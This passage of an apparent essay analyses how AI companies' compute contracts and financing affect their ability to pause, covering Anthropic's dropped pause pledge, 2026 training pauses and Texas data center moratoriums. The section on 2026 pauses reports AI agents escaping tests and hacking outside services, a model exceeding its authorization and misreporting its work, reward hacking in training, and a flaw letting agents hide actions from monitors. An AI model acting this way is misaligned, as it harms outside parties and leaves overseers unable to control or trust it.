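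Anthropic could also lose funding it has already arranged if it paused releases. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic missed them, it would lose access to that money, which equals nearly a quarter of Anthropic's cash. The possible loss of funding is a weaker incentive than a penalty of the same size, as with Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI. Rivals can't judge how strong the incentive is because Anthropic has blacked out the targets.

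### If Anthropic stopped adding capacity

Anthropic rents most of its capacity, so a building pause would mainly mean not signing new contracts. Instead, it has kept signing them. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026. By late October it had signed about $245 billion in further minimum commitments, a figure that includes leases.

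Anthropic's long contracts are in tension with Amodei's call for a slower pace. In the pause game described earlier, a developer that hopes for a joint pause does best to keep its contracts short, so that it can stop if others do. Of Anthropic's five largest contracts, only the one with SpaceX is short. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon run for seven and ten years, respectively.

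Anthropic has reasons to sign long contracts even if it would like everyone to slow down. Short-term capacity costs much more, as its third-quarter loss showed, and it expects computing to remain scarce. It can also use the capacity to serve customers during a training pause. But a company that has signed for this much capacity needs many customers, and they will be hard to attract without better models.

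Some of the contracts protect Anthropic if a supplier is late. The cloud company Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, and Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic drop capacity that arrives too late. These terms would not help if Anthropic itself wanted to slow down while its suppliers delivered on time.

Amazon's financing also gives Anthropic a reason to expand. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in three equal installments, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a set amount of computing capacity. If Anthropic delayed taking capacity, these payments could come later too.

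### What Google gets for guaranteeing the rent

Lenders to data center developers want a tenant that is certain to pay. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, so Google has promised to pay the rent on some of Anthropic's data centers if Anthropic does not. At five sites, this support helped Anthropic obtain chips through a $35 billion financing by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, according to The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, reports that Google's guarantees for all tenants reached $44 billion by July 2026, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier.

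In November, Google agreed to guarantee Anthropic's leases at Hawesville, Kentucky, where the developer TeraWulf is putting up three data center buildings. The leases run for 20 years and should bring TeraWulf about $19 billion, according to CNA's *TeraWulf gets credit backstop from Google for Anthropic data-center project*.

Google benefits by selling more TPUs, and it sometimes receives a stake in the project. For a campus in Hubbard, Texas, it is expected to get about 20% in return for guaranteeing Anthropic's rent and power bills, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Backs $15B Financing For Anthropic-Linked Texas AI Campus*. It may also be able to take over the building. When TeraWulf leased a New York site to Fluidstack in 2025, the agreement allowed Google to pay any overdue rent after a default and become the tenant, according to a TeraWulf filing from that August.

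Suppose Google has the same right in Kentucky and Anthropic stops paying the rent, which averages $950 million a year. Google could take over the lease and gain $250 million a year if another company would pay $1.2 billion for the capacity, but it would lose $350 million a year if the best offer were $600 million. As with Hyperion, any loss depends on whether other companies still want capacity. Google could also use the building for its own Gemini models, which it trains and runs on TPUs.

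If a lone pause bankrupted Anthropic, some of its data centers could therefore end up with one of its main rivals, and their capacity would remain in the AI race. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) makes this point, arguing that such guarantees look like insurance until revenue falls short, when they start to look like ownership.

The guarantee does not seem to require Anthropic to keep training. Brinsa reports that for the first six years Google can't withdraw from a Kentucky lease as long as the TPUs in the building are able to draw at least half of the power set aside for Anthropic's equipment. On this description, idle TPUs would count toward that half. The condition gives Anthropic a reason to keep using Google's chips there, but not to train larger models on them.

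Google's many roles might make a pause easier to negotiate. Oracle and its landlords would need dozens of lenders to agree to new terms, while Anthropic could ask one company for later cloud payments, looser revenue targets and help with its leases. But Google would also have reason to refuse, because it would profit if customers left Claude for Gemini.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. It removed that promise on February 24, 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Memorandum, Anthropic would consider a pause under the new policy only if it were among the leaders in AI and saw a material risk of catastrophe. itbb writes in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals the company calls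 ambitious but nonbinding.

The reason Jared Kaplan gave was that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The prospectus similarly warns that Anthropic's precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to TechCentral.ie. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

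Critics suspect that money mattered more. Tech Trenches titled its piece *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, and itbb notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the same month that it dropped the pledge. The timing is suggestive but does not show that investors asked for the change.

Most of the contracts are also hard to blame for Anthropic's policy change because they took effect after it. The Broadcom note agreement took effect on March 31, and the Google and Amazon minimums begin in April and May. Still, Anthropic may have been negotiating these contracts in February, and a strict pause pledge might have worried suppliers. It also already had about $55 billion of minimum purchases at the end of 2025, roughly twelve times its revenue that year. The contracts could have influenced the decision, but there is no public evidence that they did, and Kaplan's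 explanation is enough to explain it.

Anthropic's suppliers can make a pause expensive, but they cannot vote it down. The seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the share sale, and a trust with no financial stake in the company will elect most of the board. Amazon's shares carry no votes. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' returns against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

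The new condition would allow a pause mainly when Anthropic was ahead. That is also when Anthropic could best afford one, because customers would have no better model to switch to. The lead might not last, since no company's paid models have stayed ahead for long. If a rival overtook Anthropic a few months into a pause, the policy might no longer call for continuing it, just as customers began to leave.

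## The training pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but that summer it stopped some of its training. OpenAI stopped more of its training than Anthropic did, on two occasions, and cancelled the planned release of a new model. Both companies had already signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing capacity, so such contracts do not rule out every halt.

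Most of the paused training was reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, a scoring program rates the attempts, and training adjusts the model to favor whatever scored well. The tasks and the software around them make up an "environment". Many environments let the model run code or use other tools, so a model that misbehaves in one can do damage outside it.

The table lists the four cases. The companies made all four decisions themselves.

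| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents hacked another company during a test in July | RL on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Smaller training runs, evaluations and service to customers | Two weeks, but until August 28 for the largest run | OpenAI restarted after tightening security, and still held back some small runs |
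| Anthropic, summer | Its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, and some security testing | Service to customers and lower-risk work | "Several weeks" | Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some environments had not |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in a training run got around internet restrictions | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models | Security testing and, apparently, service to customers | 11 days | OpenAI resumed on October 1 after repairing the flaws it had found |
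| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its instructions in tests and misreported what it had done | The release planned for October | Sales of existing models | No end date | OpenAI sold a later version, GPT-6.2, that autumn, and the fate of GPT-6.1 is unclear |

### How the pauses began and ended

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped from a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On July 20, OpenAI found that agents had also compromised its research systems, and it shut down a service it used for training, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. OpenAI announced the two-week halt to reinforcement learning (RL) on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era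 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The largest planned run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted it on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), which does not give the date the hold began. If the hold began on July 20, it lasted 39 days.

OpenAI was also delaying work on Astra, its next model, because it had concluded on August 7 that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. It voluntarily told the Trump administration about the delay, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the delay.

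The September pause was wider. On September 20, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models.

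OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after having teams of agents try to break out of its research systems and repairing the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models. This suggests that customers kept their access throughout the pause.

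OpenAI disclosed the September incident five days after it happened, and announced on October 23 that it had restarted training three weeks earlier. A rival that had stopped training to match OpenAI and relied on its public statements would have paused alone for those three weeks, which is the worst outcome for a developer in the pause game described earlier. A joint pause would need much faster disclosure than the companies gave the public here.

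OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, while its training was still paused. It had designed the model to do longer jobs with less supervision. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorized and gave inaccurate accounts of its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". According to Mint, the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence, which customers would presumably have paid for, against the risk of unauthorized behavior. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the September incident, so OpenAI had two separate reasons to hold back that month.

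Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company paused its riskier environments while it built software to detect models trying to escape from them. Anthropic wrote that "the majority of RL has resumed", which suggests that much of it had stopped, but gave no figures. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already disclosed its own pause. The pauses probably overlapped, but each company was responding to its own incidents, and neither made its pause depend on the other's.

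Anthropic had also slowed parts of its business in the spring. In April, it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It moved some researchers and about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Its revenue still grew by 145% in the second quarter, so the lack of new features did not visibly slow its growth.

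In February, Anthropic threw away three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model and resumed from an earlier saved copy, because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. A company prone to the sunk-cost fallacy would have been tempted to keep the work, but three days was a small loss, and the saved copy made it easy to accept.

### What idle chips cost

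A $35,000 chip that its owner writes off over four years loses about $24 of value a day. If 100,000 of these chips sat idle for two weeks, they would lose about $34 million in value. A single training run can use that many chips, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year in late November, or about $137 million a day, so it took in $34 million roughly every six hours. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $184 million a day, or $34 million about every four and a half hours.

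The full cost of owning an idle chip is higher. By Van Nieuwerburgh's proportions, the building and power equipment would add about $17,500 per chip, or $2.40 a day when written off over 20 years. Interest at 8% on the whole $52,500 adds $11.50 a day. The total is about $38 a day per chip, or $53 million for 100,000 chips over two weeks. A developer that rents also pays for its supplier's profit.

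A much larger halt would cost more than either figure. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. In the first half of the year, about two-thirds of its compute spending went on training, research and its own use of Claude. If that share held and all of that work had stopped for two weeks, Anthropic would have paid about $1 billion for idle capacity, or between five and six days of revenue. The actual pause covered only some of its RL, so the cost must have been far lower.

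The developer bears the $24 a day whether or not it pauses, so that is not strictly a cost of pausing. The pause costs the developer whatever the chips would have produced, such as revenue from customers or an earlier release of the next model. If a new model would raise revenue by $10 billion a year, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $380 million in sales, 11 times the figure for the idle chips.

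Idle chips would not bankrupt a large developer even over much longer periods. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs in early 2025, according to an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The article also cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its compute to run models. The other 56%, used for training and experiments, would be about 280,000 chips. The table shows the cost of idling that many chips, the 100,000 above, and a hypothetical fleet of one million.

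| Chips standing idle | Two weeks | Six months | One year | One year as a share of $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $34 million | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | 2% |
| 280,000 | $94 million | $1.2 billion | $2.5 billion | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | $336 million | $4.4 billion | $8.8 billion | 18% |

OpenAI's summer pause will have some lasting costs. OpenAI now uses AI systems to monitor how its most capable models use tools, and it estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. For every 100,000 chips doing monitored work, it would need another 20,000 for monitoring, which lose about $175 million in value over a year. That is five times the cost of leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks. Stricter safety rules can therefore increase a developer's demand for chips, which benefits its suppliers.

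### What happened to the chips and the contracts

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said in its posts that it had moved chips from paused training to serving customers, so it is unclear whether either did. The chips would often have been suitable, because much of the computing in RL goes into generating the model's attempts, which is similar to answering customers' questions. Training and serving customers also compete for the same capacity. The Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that tying up half of OpenAI's chips for three months on one training run would be "pretty irresponsible", because the company needed them for other things.

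But moving chips for a few weeks is awkward. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its paused jobs one at a time and restarted each when it judged that job safe. Chips would have become available in batches, for unpredictable periods. OpenAI could also use them for its smaller training runs and safety research, which continued.

Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing capacity in the same quarter as its pause, which is the best clue to what it did with any chips the pause freed. At those prices, it had a strong reason to use spare chips. Either it moved them to other work and still needed more, or the pause did not free many. Its post does not make clear which.

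OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not say how much of the cost came from idle chips or whether it kept paying its suppliers in full. It probably did pay in full, because it had plenty of cash and its contracts likely require payment for reserved capacity, but no published figure confirms this.

It is also unknown whether any lender or supplier objected, or whether any covenant came close to a breach. A breach seems unlikely because CoreWeave's coverage tests run once a quarter, so an 11-day pause can begin and end between two of them. The pause also leaves the payments they measure unchanged. The trigger for the cash trap that names OpenAI is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pause brought the trap closer to taking effect.

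Bond prices are also weak evidence, because news of Oracle's force majeure notice at Project Jupiter broke on September 24 and OpenAI disclosed its September incident the next day. Investors who sold AI debt that week could have been reacting to either event or to neither.

The financing could have encouraged managers to restart sooner than they otherwise would, an effect that loan documents would not show. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the view that market pressure will help decide how long such efforts last, which is plausible but hard to test from outside.

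### Whether short pauses show a weak commitment or a strong one

The pauses could be read as proof that the commitment is weak. The two developers with the largest computing bills stopped some of their most important work when they saw a safety reason to, and nothing in the public record shows that either was penalized under a contract. Anthropic even disclosed its pause less than two months before it filed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI halted training twice in one summer, so a rival would have been wrong to assume that it could never do so.

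The opposite reading is that the companies paused to fix problems without deciding to scale back. Each training pause was over, or mostly over, within weeks. OpenAI restarted its largest run as soon as its new security rules were in place, and it released Astra less than a week later. On this view, a company with heavy debts has as much reason as any other to stop and fix problems. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that neither company fully paused, and that campaigners for an AI pause have something far broader and longer in mind.

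A short pause is not necessarily evidence of financial pressure. Axios reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that slowing down means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than delaying for a fixed period. If the repairs took 11 days, an 11-day pause was long enough, and a company with no debts would have stopped for just as long. Anthropic's bills also did not force it to restart within weeks, since by the estimate in the last section it could go a year without releasing a model even if it lost half its revenue.

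It therefore matters whether the companies had met the standard when they restarted, but outsiders can only partly check this. On October 22, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. These findings do not show that OpenAI restarted too early, but they do show that outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

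A short pause is also weak evidence for either reading, because it is likely under both. Suppose a developer tightly bound by its contracts would pause for two weeks after a serious security failure 80% of the time, and an unbound developer 90% of the time. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the developer was bound would lower it only to 47% after the pause. A six-month halt while rivals kept going would be much stronger evidence. If a bound developer would do that 5% of the time and an unbound one 40%, the same person would lower the chance from 50% to 11%. These percentages are invented, but any reasonable ones would give a similar contrast.

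The pauses rule out the simplest version of the burned-bridge argument, in which stopping at all is ruinous, but not the version in which the losses from stopping start small and rise steeply once customers begin to leave.

The shelved GPT-6.1 release comes closest to testing that version, because OpenAI gave up a product while its competitors kept selling theirs. In late October, Mowshowitz judged in thezvi that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. OpenAI's sales stalled in October and November, the first months it could have sold GPT-6.1. Its annualized revenue of $50 billion was about 20% below target, a shortfall of roughly $12.5 billion a year, or $34 million a day. That daily shortfall is about what 100,000 idle chips would have cost OpenAI over two weeks.

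The share of that gap caused by shelving GPT-6.1 is unknown. The poor reception of GPT-6.2 probably accounts for much of it, and GPT-6.1 might have disappointed customers too. OpenAI also kept releasing models, so the decision delayed only one product and was much milder than a full release pause. But even if it caused only a tenth of the gap, it would have cost more over two weeks than leaving 100,000 chips idle. OpenAI shelved the model anyway, which is better evidence that it is free to stop than either of its training pauses.

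None of the four cases involved a pause in building. In the posts describing their pauses, neither company announced any cut to its orders for computing capacity, and Anthropic signed large new contracts between July and October. Its suppliers were evidently still willing to sign with it even though it had halted some of its training and was calling for an industry-wide slowdown.

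## Halts imposed by governments, and contracts that allow for them

The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose in 2026 were short, and both companies kept ordering capacity. A government can order a halt that companies would not choose. Its order may also stop their rivals, and a contract may excuse a company that misses its obligations because it obeyed. Several American states and counties halted or tried to halt data center construction in 2026, and the halt with the most capacity at stake was in Texas.

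### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told state officials to audit every data center applying to join the main Texas power grid, and to let none move forward until the audit was finished. The Public Utility Commission, which regulates utilities, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, were responsible for the audit. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), ERCOT had requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centers.

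The same day, ERCOT suspended Batch Zero, its first group study of large applicants. It also stopped approving power for data centers of 75 megawatts or more, as The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers.

The order had large gaps. It did not cover sites that generate all their own power, or about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). El Paso, where Meta is building a campus, is in one of those counties. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large data centers could face delays, though IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* points out that a developer could get around the pause by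 installing gas turbines on site. In October, campaigners noticed that the environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits despite the permit freeze. The agency then suspended those permits and switched to paper applications, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

The pause cost most at sites that were nearly ready to open. At a 200-megawatt campus like Van Nieuwerburgh's example, chips that the owner already has and writes off over four years lose about $114 million in value for every month they wait for power. If the owner hasn't bought the chips yet, its main cost is interest on everything else, about $18 million a month at 8%. ERCOT asked to keep the most advanced projects in its regular checks of grid stability during the audit, six in August and perhaps seventeen in November, according to Gibson Dunn's *What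 Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). This would have limited the delay for the sites where it cost the most.

Under draft rules, a large project that withdrew would pay the utility's costs so far and get back only 20% of the rest of its deposit. If it had put down $50 million and the utility had spent $10 million, it would recover $8 million and forfeit $32 million, whereas it would forfeit nothing by staying in line. The burned-bridge argument depends on charges of this kind, though this one is tiny next to the cost of a campus and would mostly affect developers that had applied on speculation. The National Law Review expected regulators to soften the rule because they wanted a shorter queue.

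It also advised lenders to plan for open-ended delays and to release money only as projects reached milestones. What lenders did is harder to see, but they were still lending in early December, when CoreWeave sold its $4.35 billion loan.

Abbott lost his bid for reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passed new protections (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*). The environmental agency was issuing permits again by November 16, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. By December 3, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six had agreed to let it publish their answers (KEDT, 2026, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present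 its findings a week later.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, and the legislative session runs until May. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an investor who pointed to an interview in which she said the moratorium would apply only to new permits. The research firm Modo Energy counts 25 gigawatts under construction in Texas, 4.6 gigawatts with permits and 90 gigawatts that developers have only announced or begun to study. A ban on new permits would therefore hold up the last 90 gigawatts, about three-quarters of the total, on which companies have spent little so far.

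### Other moratoriums and what they put at risk

On July 14, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers, which lasts a year, according to Kilpatrick's *The Unique Schedule Risk of Government Action in Data Center Construction*. Legislators in fourteen states have introduced similar bills. Maine's legislature passed one in April, covering sites that draw 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it, according to the law firm Crowell. In May, a Minnesota judge temporarily halted construction of a Google campus over its environmental review. The general contractor estimated that the delay would cost at least $5 million, according to Andrews Myers' *Sharing the Risk*.

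Hill County, Texas, barred new data center construction in May. RCM Hill, a developer planning a 1,235-megawatt site there, sued, and the county ended its moratorium. The company had spent nearly $1 million on rights to the land, while a campus of that size would cost about $50 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. It was fighting for future profits, so a firm can resist a halt even when its sunk costs are small.

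Estimates of the capacity at risk are much larger than the amount any current rule would stop. Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs calculated after the November elections that states where Democrats were likely to add restrictions held about 45% of planned US capacity, with 25% in Texas alone. The 45% counts everything planned in those states. The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms* reports that Abbott's permit freeze put almost a fifth of a national pipeline of 253 gigawatts, or roughly 50 gigawatts, at risk of delay. Jefferies analysts quoted in the article expect Hinojosa's victory to raise costs more than it shrinks the Texas pipeline.

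A halt on building hurts companies that need new sites and may help those that already have plenty. The day after the election, CoreWeave's shares fell 9.9%, while Amazon's rose 6.1% and Microsoft's 6.7%. CoreWeave must finish more sites to collect most of its contracted revenue, and Amazon and Microsoft could charge more for existing capacity if it became scarcer. But the large companies' shares also fell the next day, so investors may have decided that a halt was bad for everyone. According to Freedom Bunker, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to lower expectations for the following year's building.

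### Whether an order would excuse a developer

These measures stop construction and power connections. If the federal government instead ordered developers to stop training their most capable models for a year, a developer renting capacity under a take-or-pay contract would want to know whether it still had to pay.

A developer ordered to stop training would first look to the force majeure clause in its contract, the kind of term Oracle invoked at Project Jupiter. Quinn Emanuel's *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) advises companies to ask which obligation the event prevented. The developer's obligation is to pay, which an order to stop training does not prevent. The supplier can still provide the chips, and the developer can still use them to serve customers. Under ordinary wording, the developer would probably owe the full amount, just as if it had chosen to pause.

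A government order to halt helps the developer only if the contract treats it as a reason to suspend minimum payments. New York courts excuse a party only if the clause specifically includes the event that prevented performance, while Delaware courts are more willing to enforce a broad phrase such as "any cause beyond reasonable control". Neither approach would excuse a pause the developer chose itself, because the developer controls its own decisions. A voluntary pause at a government's request probably wouldn't be excused either.

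Some clauses also require the event to have been unforeseeable. Quinn Emanuel notes that a party challenging a claim can search the other side's public disclosures for evidence that it knew of the risk. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a mechanism for a global pause, so it would struggle to argue that a pause order was unforeseeable under any contract it signed later. Companies that call for a pause therefore have more reason than others to name a pause order in their contracts.

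A change-of-law clause sets out who pays when new rules make a contract more expensive or harder to perform. According to Kilpatrick, a force majeure clause in a construction contract usually gives the builder more time but no extra money, while a change-of-law clause can give both. A similar clause in a computing contract could let an AI developer buy less or split the cost with its supplier.

Without a suitable clause, the developer could turn to general contract law. Impracticability excuses a party when an unexpected event makes its own performance extremely difficult, and courts have long accepted that a government order can be such an event. But a halt on training would not make it impracticable to pay for the cluster, so a related doctrine, frustration of purpose, fits better. In a 1903 English case, a man had rented rooms to watch the coronation procession of Edward VII, which organizers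 postponed because the king was ill. The court ruled that he did not have to pay the balance of the rent, because the procession was the whole point of the rental. A developer that had rented a cluster solely to train one model could make the same argument, though it would be much weaker if the cluster could also serve customers. A detailed force majeure clause may also prevent a party from using these doctrines.

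The table shows who would usually bear the loss, though individual contracts could differ.

| Contract | Developer chooses to stop training | Government orders training to stop | Government orders building to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer rents capacity from a cloud company | Developer pays in full | Developer pays, unless a clause suspends its minimum payments | Developer pays only for capacity it has received, and the cloud company loses the rest of the revenue |
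| Site owner hires a builder | No direct effect | No direct effect | Builder gets more time, but extra money only if the contract provides it |
| Site owner borrows from a lender | No effect while the tenant pays | No effect while the tenant pays | Interest continues, and a missed completion date may put the loan in default |

A training order would therefore fall mainly on developers and a building order mainly on their suppliers. Relief may also stop partway along the chain of contracts. If a developer could suspend its payments to a cloud company that still owed its lenders, the order would only move the loss to the cloud company. Claiming too much relief is also risky, because a court that rejected the claim could treat the notice requesting it as a refusal to perform the contract.

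An order that bound both developers in the pause game would work like an enforceable treaty, so a large enough charge for pausing could still cancel the gain. An American order would not bind a developer in another country.

### Who would resist a pause

marcom's claim about AI companies, that every new data center creates a constituency against slowing down, also applies to many others. Builders want the work, states want the investment, and lenders want their loans repaid. Pension savers may hold data center debt through investment funds without knowing it. Texas gives data center developers more than $1 billion a year in tax breaks, according to IBTimes UK. Weber (2026) reported in *Why is Texas Gov. Greg Abbott pausing permits* that President Trump called Abbott's audit a mistake, and that the political scientist Mark Jones expected opponents of data centers to face a difficult fight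 against the industry's lobbyists.

Jones described the opponents as "a small but vocal group" and said a larger group of Texans was uneasy. By the autumn, opposition looked much broader. An October poll found that 79% of likely Texas voters supported limits on the number of data centers, and a national exit poll found that 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their community, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, states with a great deal of planned investment. Some Republicans, including Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio, also backed halts.

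The election is imperfect evidence because Democrats did well nationally for many reasons and Abbott had already paused approvals. Still, voters elected candidates who promised to slow the investment down, despite its scale.

Fear of stranded assets may also have turned people against building data centers. If data centers never open, or close early, other electricity customers could have to pay for power lines built to serve them. That worry helps explain why, under Texas's draft rules, 80% of a departing project's remaining deposit would be kept for the benefit of other customers. Regulators have also proposed a standard contract under which a data center would pay all its connection costs and a minimum bill based on the power it had reserved. Like a take-or-pay contract, a minimum bill protects households and makes a site's owner more reluctant to reserve power, but it also reduces what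 the owner saves by shutting the site down.

Voters' complaints about data centers mostly concern water, electricity bills, noise and land. These are reasons to stop new construction, and they do not depend on whether a developer is training a larger model in an existing building. The owner of a finished site might support a building ban because it would keep competitors out. A training pause would face different opponents, including the companies waiting for OpenAI or Anthropic to pay them, and would give people living near data centers little of what they want.

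### What an expected rescue would do

A government could reduce resistance to a pause by promising to cover the losses. It could buy stranded data centers, as in Ramzanali's proposal to turn them into a public cloud. It could also guarantee loans in advance. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might backstop some of the financing for AI chips, then said OpenAI was not asking for this. David Sacks, who was then advising the White House on AI, said there would be no federal bailout.

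How much a government promises to pay for a failed data center matters more than whether it promises to buy one. In the earlier example of a data center that cost 100 and would be worth either 160 or 60, building at once gained 10 and waiting a year gained 30, less the cost of the delay. If the government promises to buy any failed data center for 90, building at once gains 25, and the owner will wait only if the delay costs less than 5, rather than less than 20. If the government promises the full 100, waiting has no advantage.

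If a government bought failed sites at their market price of 60, none of these figures would change. Buying them from a bankruptcy court, after owners and lenders had taken their losses, would be closer to this case. Buying sites at cost would make a pause easier to order later, because owners would have no reason to fight it, but it would also encourage them to build more before the order came. Companies might also borrow more in the hope of becoming too large for the government to let them fail, in which case their debt would commit the government as well as the companies.

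### Writing a pause into the contract

A company could instead agree on the terms of a pause before it needs one, and some of the tools already exist. A force majeure clause can name government moratoriums, and a change-of-law clause can divide the cost of new rules. Companies can also insure against delays in opening a site, but these policies usually pay only when physical damage causes the delay. Insurance against some political risks is available too, but it mostly covers the actions of foreign governments.

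No publicly disclosed AI financing deal lets a developer postpone payments if an independent evaluator finds its models too dangerous to keep training. The idea has a precedent in government debt. Since 2015, a clause in some of Grenada's bonds has let the country postpone payments after a severe hurricane, and Grenada used it after Hurricane Beryl in 2024.

Insurance against a safety pause also seems to exist only as an idea. An insurer could cover one developer's pause with premiums from many others. But if ten developers each had $5 billion of cover and a government stopped all of them at once, the insurer would owe $50 billion. Private insurers would probably exclude that case, so only a government could cover it, which would amount to promising to bail out the developers.

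Developers in financial trouble could abuse the payment holiday. Suppose a developer owes a cloud company 10 a month, and a safety finding lets it put off six payments by a year each at 9% interest, which comes to 5.4. A financially healthy developer that could borrow the same 60 at 6% would pay only 3.6, so it would have no financial reason to use the clause. A developer whose lenders wanted 18%, the yield on one CoreWeave bond in late November, would pay 10.8 to borrow that amount. The holiday would save it 5.4, so it would gain from a false alarm if stopping training cost it less than that.

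Raising the holiday's interest rate to 18% would remove this saving, and a financially sound developer could still pause and pay its bills on time. But a developer that could not borrow at any interest rate would take the holiday anyway, so the trigger needs to be hard to fake. A hurricane is harder to fake than a failed model evaluation, because a developer chooses which models to show an evaluator and could train one to fail. The cloud company would also have a reason to dispute every finding, since it would still owe payments to its own lenders while it waited to be paid.

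The parties could require the developer to stop all its largest training runs, let the cloud company help choose the evaluator, and give the cloud company a matching holiday on its own loans. They could also limit the developer to one holiday every few years. That limit would make false alarms less tempting, but it might leave a developer without one when it next needed it. OpenAI's two security failures in 2026 came about two months apart.
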